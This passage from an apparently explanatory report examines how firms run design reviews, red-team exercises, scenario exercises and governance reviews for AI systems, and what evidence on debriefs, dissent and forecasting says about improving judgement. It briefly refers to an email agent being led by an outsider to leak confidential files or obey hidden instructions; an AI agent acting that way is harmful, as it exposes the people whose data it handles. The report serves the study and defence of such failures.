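Ali and colleagues found related obstacles in 25 interviews, mostly with people whose job was to bring ethics into product development at technology companies. Ethics work is broader than red-teaming, but both give product teams unwelcome findings to act on.

Launch dates were the main obstacle. Interviewees said that product teams were usually friendly but had no time, because leaders set schedules to beat investors' expectations. A former engineer said that no vice-president would defend a team that delayed a launch. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) reports that product teams had the final say and sometimes made ethical decisions without consulting the ethics team. The problem seems widespread, since more than 120 of the 161 studies reviewed in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) mention that companies give responsible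 AI work lower priority than other AI development.

Metrics made the conflict worse. Companies judged teams by numbers such as revenue and monthly users, and the benefit of preventing harm is hard to count. One intern had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it, but he never saw evidence that strong. Some product teams also assumed that fairness work would make their models less accurate, although one interviewee said this didn't happen in practice.

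Frequent reorganisations then broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. The same intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier teams had already tried. A red-team finding can be lost in the same way if its owner moves and nobody takes it over.

These obstacles leave individuals to push for changes at some risk to their careers. One interviewee left a company because he expected to have to blow the whistle without protection. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) also describes an emotional and moral burden on people who keep raising fairness concerns in organisations focused on speed and productivity.

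### Remedies and their evidence

| Obstacle | Remedy | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance and launch pressure | Test a prototype, and reserve time for repairs before announcing a launch date | Interviewees told Ali and colleagues that early reviews went better, but the study made no controlled comparison |
| Inertia | Bring in outsiders, and include known attacks in every exercise | Ren and colleagues propose involving outsiders but did not test it. Park and colleagues tested AI-suggested attacks, a related remedy |
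| Mediocracy | Leaders write down which failures are unacceptable, beyond the legal minimum | Ren and colleagues propose leadership support and clear principles, but did not test them |
| Metrics | Report retest results for severe findings alongside revenue and user numbers | One interviewee told Ali and colleagues that an ethics metric at the top would change everything. The study did not test this |
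| Reorganisations | Assign findings to roles, and require a written handover when people move | Ali and colleagues document the problem but did not test a remedy |
| Personal risk | Let testers report to someone outside the product team, and forbid retaliation | Ali and colleagues recommend more institutional support and whistleblower protection, but did not test either |

Starting earlier is probably the best option, because both interview studies support it. Even a firm that runs its only full exercise on the release candidate can give two testers a day with the first working version.

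The experiment with the shopping chatbot is the only controlled test in the table. With AI help, the students tried an average of 3.3 kinds of attack instead of 2.5, and their average success rate rose from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent. But most had never done red-teaming, and the students judged success themselves while using tools that flagged failures. Six said the AI's suggestions had narrowed their thinking. The experiment therefore shows that AI can help beginners try more kinds of attack, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can help an experienced team that has run out of ideas.

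Tying the product manager's bonus to closed findings could backfire, because it gives her a reason to close them early or discourage testers from reporting more. A retest by someone outside her team limits early closure but doesn't keep her from discouraging reports.

Some of these remedies also depend on people who don't see safety as their job. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points out that research on responsible AI (RAI) has focused on committed advocates, and that it is unclear whether the same support works for everyone else. Repairs to the email agent are therefore more likely to get done if they are in an engineer's normal task list than in a separate ethics register she has to remember to open.

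### How the practices feed one another

Each practice can provide input for the next. For the email agent, the design review provided the red team's threat model, the red team found a leak that suggested the scenario, and the scenario exercise exposed a decision that nobody was responsible for.

Findings also have to inform the next round of exercises and reviews. The next red team should start by testing whether an outsider can make the agent paste a confidential file into a reply, since the release review left that question open. The design review for the firm's next agent should start with a named person who can switch it off, so that the firm doesn't have to rediscover the need for one.

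Findings can easily get lost between practices because different people organise each one. Before a session ends, the organiser should send one written question, addressed by name, to whoever runs the next practice. That person should reply in writing, even if only to say that there was no time to address it.

### A year in staff hours

The firm expects one design review a month, because it now plans several AI products and any new model, tool or department reopens an earlier review. Red-team exercises take place in January, April, July and October, which leaves the following month for repairs and retests before governance reviews in March, June, September and December. Scenario exercises are in May and November, so each can use a finding from the month before.

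| Practice | Times a year | Staff hours each time | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint design review | 12 | 18: six people read for an hour and meet for two | 216 |
| Red-team exercise | 4 | 320: eight people work a 40-hour week | 1,280 |
| Scenario exercise | 2 | 36: ten people meet for two hours, plus 16 hours to prepare and write the report | 72 |
| Governance review | 4 | 28: 12 hours to assemble the evidence, four to challenge it, and a two-hour meeting of six people | 112 |
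| Total | 22 | | 1,680 |

The total is roughly one full-time employee's hours for a year. Red-team exercises take 76 per cent of it, while the two scenario exercises together take less time than two testers spend in one red-team week. If the firm has to save hours, it could use a smaller red team for products that can't send or delete anything. Cutting the scenario exercises would save very little.

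The calendar includes no hours for repairs. If the year produced another 40 findings, and each took ten hours to fix and two to retest, the firm would need 480 more hours. It should reserve those hours before it books the fourth red-team exercise. If it can't, cancelling that exercise would free 320 hours to work on weaknesses it already knows about.

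## Whether the practices improve judgement

The software firm plans to spend 1,680 staff hours a year on the four practices, but there is little direct evidence of how much they will improve its judgement. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review from August 2026, covers 161 empirical studies of how companies try to develop AI responsibly. Of these, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some overlap, and only two ran controlled experiments.

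Interviews are a good way to learn why an engineer ignores a checklist, but they can't show what would have happened without the checklist. The interview studies averaged 27 participants. People who work on responsible AI also have some reason to think well of it. Few researchers interview the same people again. One researcher interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

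Taking AI risk seriously doesn't in itself make people good at judging it. In one of the reviewed studies, data scientists trusted charts from a tool they didn't fully understand and used them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour. A review meeting could likewise make a group more confident without making it more accurate.

The review includes only peer-reviewed work up to August 2025, and just nine of its studies had participants from Asia. Newer experiments, such as the AI-assisted hazard workshops, fill part of the gap, but they mostly count the ideas participants produce and don't track anyone's later decisions.

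### Finding problems, changing decisions, learning

Saying that a practice works can mean that it finds problems, changes decisions, or improves its participants' later judgement. It could do any one of these without the others.

The claim that these practices find problems has the most support, since red teams have found plenty. It is harder to show that the organisation would otherwise have missed those problems, or that ordinary testing would have found fewer in the same number of hours. That requires comparing methods on the same system, and the few comparisons that exist have weaknesses. For example, the reports that STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) finds more problems than older methods come from people who promote it.

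To show that a practice changed a decision, someone has to know what the decision would have been without it. The simplest evidence is a note, written before the review, of what the decision-maker intends to do. Without such notes, the only evidence is individual cases, such as Microsoft's conditions on the radiology feature and OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which outsiders know about mainly from the companies. A changed decision also isn't necessarily a better one, since a review can delay a harmless product.

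Testing the third claim, that the practices improve judgement, means checking whether people who take part in one then do better on a new case, preferably scored by someone who doesn't know who took part. Nobody seems to have tested this for any of the four practices in AI. Researchers in other fields have tested parts of them, mainly debriefs, organised dissent and forecasting.

### Debriefs

In a debrief, people go over something they have just done and plan what to do differently. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined 46 samples totalling 2,136 people or teams. They counted a session as a debrief only if participants worked out lessons for themselves, discussed a specific event, used more than one source of information and were there to learn rather than to be graded. This definition would cover the discussion at the end of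 a scenario exercise but not a release review, which would fail the last condition.

Debriefed people and teams outperformed the comparison groups by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average debriefed participant would do better than about 75 per cent of those without a debrief, compared with 50 per cent if debriefs made no difference. The paper's headline figure of a 25 per cent improvement matches this gap of 25 percentile points and does not mean that people made a quarter fewer mistakes.

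Excluding three extreme results reduces the effect of debriefing to 0.54. The effect was 0.58 in studies with objective measures and 1.07 in studies that relied on ratings, which is a good reason to distrust any evaluation of an AI exercise that only asks participants whether they improved. Many of the studies did not assign people at random, so the debriefed teams may have been better to begin with. However, studies with a separate control group found about the same effect as those that compared people with their own earlier performance, which makes that explanation less likely.

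A later paper, Keiser and Arthur's *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the after-action review (or debrief)* (2020), found a larger effect, 0.79, across 61 studies with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. But according to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies, that figure combines performance with other outcomes, including satisfaction and confidence. It is therefore not a better estimate of how much people's judgement improves.

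The two analyses reached different conclusions about how to run a debrief. In Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's data, debriefs with a facilitator had three times the effect of those without one (0.75 against 0.25), but only two samples had no facilitator. Keiser and Arthur found that team debriefs worked best when the team led itself. They also found that objective records, such as a video, consistently helped, while Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that records made almost no difference. Records take little effort to provide, so the software firm may as well show everyone the note-taker's timings. It still needs an outside facilitator to run the scenario, but she could let the group lead its own debrief.

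The scenario exercise is the closest of the four practices to what these studies tested. Forty of the 46 samples involved simulations, and the debriefs lasted only about 18 minutes on average. But people in such studies usually repeat a similar task soon afterwards, and they have about three debriefs on average. The software firm's exercises are six months apart, and by November the agent may have a new model and different permissions.

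Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues (2022), in *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance*, tested whether the benefit lasts. Students practised escaping from a burning building in a computer simulation. After each of the first four sessions, one randomly chosen group spent ten minutes on a debrief while the others did an unrelated reading task. About 12 weeks later, 84 students came back and tried a similar building. The debriefed students had lost more of their skill but recovered it faster, though neither difference was statistically significant. A study of this size could easily miss a small benefit. Muñoz and colleagues also describe an earlier trial in which anaesthetists' test scores were 3.5 per cent higher six to nine months after a single debriefed session, while a control group's scores did not change.

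The firm shouldn't assume that what people learn in May will still help them in November. A written shutdown procedure doesn't fade as memory does, and a ten-minute monthly drill would give the duty manager and deputy the repetition that two long exercises can't.

### Assigned and real dissent

The person running a review can ask one member to argue against the plan as a devil's advocate. In 1990 Charles Schwenk combined the results of the experiments on this technique and found that decision-makers who heard a critique from a devil's advocate generally did better than those who received only an expert's recommendation.

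*Uncovering hidden profiles* tested devil's advocacy on teams whose members each held different information, so they could identify the best choice only by pooling it. The lawyer and the engineers at the design review are in much the same position. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that just talked, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out. The paper adds that the benefit may shrink when the crucial information is more deeply hidden, even though teams need the most help then.

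Real disagreement seems to work better than assigned disagreement. An experiment published in 2001 compared a member who truly held a minority view with three kinds of devil's advocate: one the group knew privately agreed with the assigned position, one it knew privately disagreed, and one whose private view it didn't know. Groups with the real dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three advocates. An earlier study had found that people who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of further arguments for what they already believed, which may explain the difference.

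These findings are compatible. A devil's advocate is probably better than no opposition and worse than a colleague who sincerely disagrees. But the findings come from groups that made one decision in a single session. In an AI review, the lawyer who objects to the email agent has to work with the product manager next week, and may know that the managing director wants to launch. Dissenters have more to lose in a company than in a laboratory, so there may be less real dissent.

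The first step in a review is to look for someone who already disagrees. The private lists and estimates that members write beforehand will often reveal one, and the chair can ask that person to speak early. If nobody disagrees, inviting a sceptic from another department makes more sense than asking a supporter of the project to argue against it.

### Forecasting, with training and in teams

Forecasting experiments come closest to measuring judgement itself, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. The usual measure is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better.

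Suppose the firm had asked everyone before the red-team week how likely the testers were to get a confidential file out of the agent without an approval prompt by Friday. The lead engineer privately says 20 per cent, then raises his estimate to 60 per cent after hearing the security engineer's reasons.

| Lead engineer's forecast | Score if a file gets out | Score if none does |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent, before the discussion | (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 | (0 − 0.2)² = 0.04 |
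| 60 per cent, after the discussion | (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 | (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 |

A file did get out, so the discussion cut his error from 0.64 to 0.16. If no file had got out, the same change of mind would have increased his error. The scoring rule also encourages honesty, because nobody can expect a better score by stating a number they don't believe.

In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) used this measure in a two-year contest on 199 questions about world politics, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date. They randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in online teams. The training took about 45 minutes and covered how to start from how often similar events happen, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence.

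Training in probability and working in teams both improved forecasts. In the first year, for forecasts made midway through a question's life, training cut the average Brier score of people working alone by 10 per cent. Untrained teams scored about 18 per cent better than untrained individuals, and trained teams scored 25 per cent better. People who worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts did better over the year than those who saw no forecasts, but worse than the teams, which suggests that exchanging reasons helps more than seeing numbers. But the teams had also received advice on how to criticise each other usefully, so the experiment can't separate the effect of talking from the effect of that advice.

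The training result held up over four years of the tournaments. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) found that individual skill was surprisingly consistent over time. A firm that keeps scores could therefore learn whose estimates deserve more weight, and these may not be the most senior people.

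The volunteers were unusual in that they all had a degree, almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training, and they chose which questions to answer. They also got far better feedback than most AI reviewers do, because their questions had definite answers and stayed open for 102 days on average, and they could see their scores. A reviewer who approves an agent may never learn whether the approval was wise, and by the time a harm appears, the agent may run on a different model.

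The firm causes some of this feedback problem itself, because it can use a red-team exercise to check a forecast from the design review within weeks. The governance review can also supply forecasts to check. For example, the lawyer wrote that she expected a colleague to receive someone's sick note within three months, and she could have put a probability on it.

Forecasts made in a review are hard to score if the firm acts on them. Suppose reviewers forecast a 60 per cent chance that an AI agent will leak data by sending it outside the firm, and the firm responds by disabling outside sending. The leak can't then happen, so the forecast looks too high. The firm can avoid this by asking reviewers to forecast the results of tests on a frozen copy of the agent. It can also ask conditional questions, such as "If we enable outside sending in April, will the agent leak data?", and score only those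 whose condition is met.

The third difficulty, which has no such remedy, is that forecasting scores measure only how well people judge risks that somebody has already named. Participants in a hazard session also have to think of the questions, which tournament organisers write for forecasters. A team could be excellent at estimating how often the agent obeys a hidden instruction and still never ask what the agent pastes into a reply.

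### Measuring judgement inside one organisation

The easiest measure is to ask participants for a private estimate before and after each session. This shows whether people changed their minds, but agreement is easy to mistake for improvement. Suppose five people put the chance of a leak at 10, 20, 20, 30 and 60 per cent, then all settle on 25 after a discussion. If the leak happens, their average Brier score has risen from 0.55 to 0.56, where lower is better. The group feels more certain, but its estimates are slightly less accurate because the person with the best estimate lowered it from 60 to 25.

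The organiser should therefore keep the estimates and score them once the answers are known. Each question needs a deadline and a definition that an outsider could apply. For example, "Will the approval prompt work?" is too vague to score, but it could be rewritten as "Will at least eight of ten staff notice the wrong recipient in the March test?"

It takes many questions to tell how well someone forecasts. If a kind of event happens 40 per cent of the time, an engineer who always forecasts 40 per cent will average a score of 0.24 in the long run, and one who always forecasts 60 per cent will average 0.28. On any single question, though, their scores differ by 0.20 in one direction or the other, so the average difference doesn't reach twice its standard error until they have answered nearly 100 independent questions. With eight questions in each of its 12 yearly design reviews, the firm would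 need a year, or somewhat longer because questions about the same agent aren't fully independent.

Mellers and colleagues' contest asked forecasters whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20 per cent and lowered their estimates as the months passed without such a death. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which counted as a yes. Trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained people working alone. A firm that judged its reviewers by a single unexpected event could easily replace the better ones.

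Brier scores are almost useless for judging forecasts of rare disasters. If a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance, someone who says 1 per cent can expect a score of 0.0099 and someone who says it is impossible can expect 0.0100. No organisation will run enough exercises to tell the two forecasters apart. Organisations can only score forecasts of more common events that might lead to the disaster, such as an employee approving a false address, and hope that skill at forecasting those events carries over to forecasting the disaster.

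Old cases can be used to test judgement without waiting for new outcomes. The organiser collects 40 findings or incidents whose outcome is known, removes the outcome and anything that identifies the product, and has staff rate 20 of them in January and the other 20 in December. Half the staff rate the two sets in the opposite order, so that an easier second set isn't mistaken for progress. The cases have to be unfamiliar, so a small firm will need to take them from another company or from less famous public incidents. Someone who doesn't know which ratings were made in January then compares them all with what happened.

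The same blind method works for written records. An outside lawyer and an outside engineer could read this year's and last year's impact assessments, undated and in random order, and say which they would rather rely on. This is less objective than a forecast, but it covers things forecasts miss, including whether the group thought of the right risks.

If scores rise over a year, this may be because staff have got to know the product or because the worst forecaster left. The firm can measure improvement without a comparison group, but it needs one to learn what caused the improvement.

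### A trial of review formats

A trial could randomly assign projects to either their company's usual design review or a revised one of the same length, since no project should get a weaker review than it would have had anyway. In the revised format, members send in private estimates first, someone who disagrees speaks early, and the last 15 minutes go to a debrief on how past forecasts turned out. The trial wouldn't show which change was responsible for any improvement, but it makes sense to find out first whether the changes have any effect together.

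The organisers pair projects of similar size and risk, and toss a coin to decide which project in each pair gets the revised format. Each reviewer uses only one format, since people who have learned to write estimates beforehand may keep doing so under the other format. Once a project has a working version, a red team that doesn't know which format was used spends two days attacking it.

| Claim | Measure |
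|---|---|
| The review finds problems | The number of hazards in its record that an outside engineer, who doesn't know the format, confirms as real and serious |
| The review changes decisions for the better | The number of severe failures left for the red team to find, along with the decision-maker's written intention before and after the review |
| Reviewers become better judges | Their Brier scores six months later, on 20 questions about products that none of them reviewed |

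The organisers should choose and publish the main measure before they start. The best choice is probably the number of failures left for the red team to find, because a review then earns no credit for listing a hazard without getting anyone to deal with it.

The main obstacle is the size of the trial. It would need about 64 projects in each format to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which is roughly the effect of a debrief compared with none. Two reasonable formats may differ by less, and detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 projects each. *Within-team debriefing vs. instructor-led debriefing for simulation-based education* (Boet, Bould and colleagues, 2013) reports a smaller trial, in which 40 operating-room teams, totalling 120 people, went through a simulated crisis before and after one of two kinds of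 debrief. The teams improved, with no significant difference between the formats, but with about 20 teams in each group, the trial was only likely to detect a large difference. It also had no group without a debrief, so practice alone could explain the improvement.

Microsoft conducts more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews a year, so it could run the larger version alone in about a year. It would have to spread each format over many groups of reviewers, because if one panel handled all the revised reviews, nobody could tell whether the format or the panel had caused a difference in results. Ten companies like the software firm, with a dozen reviews each, would together have nearly enough for the smaller version. They would have to agree on what counts as a severe failure and share their results with an outsider who would publish them regardless of the outcome. The software firm itself would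 only have to toss a coin before each design review, have the members answer eight questions in private, and spend two days red-teaming each product.
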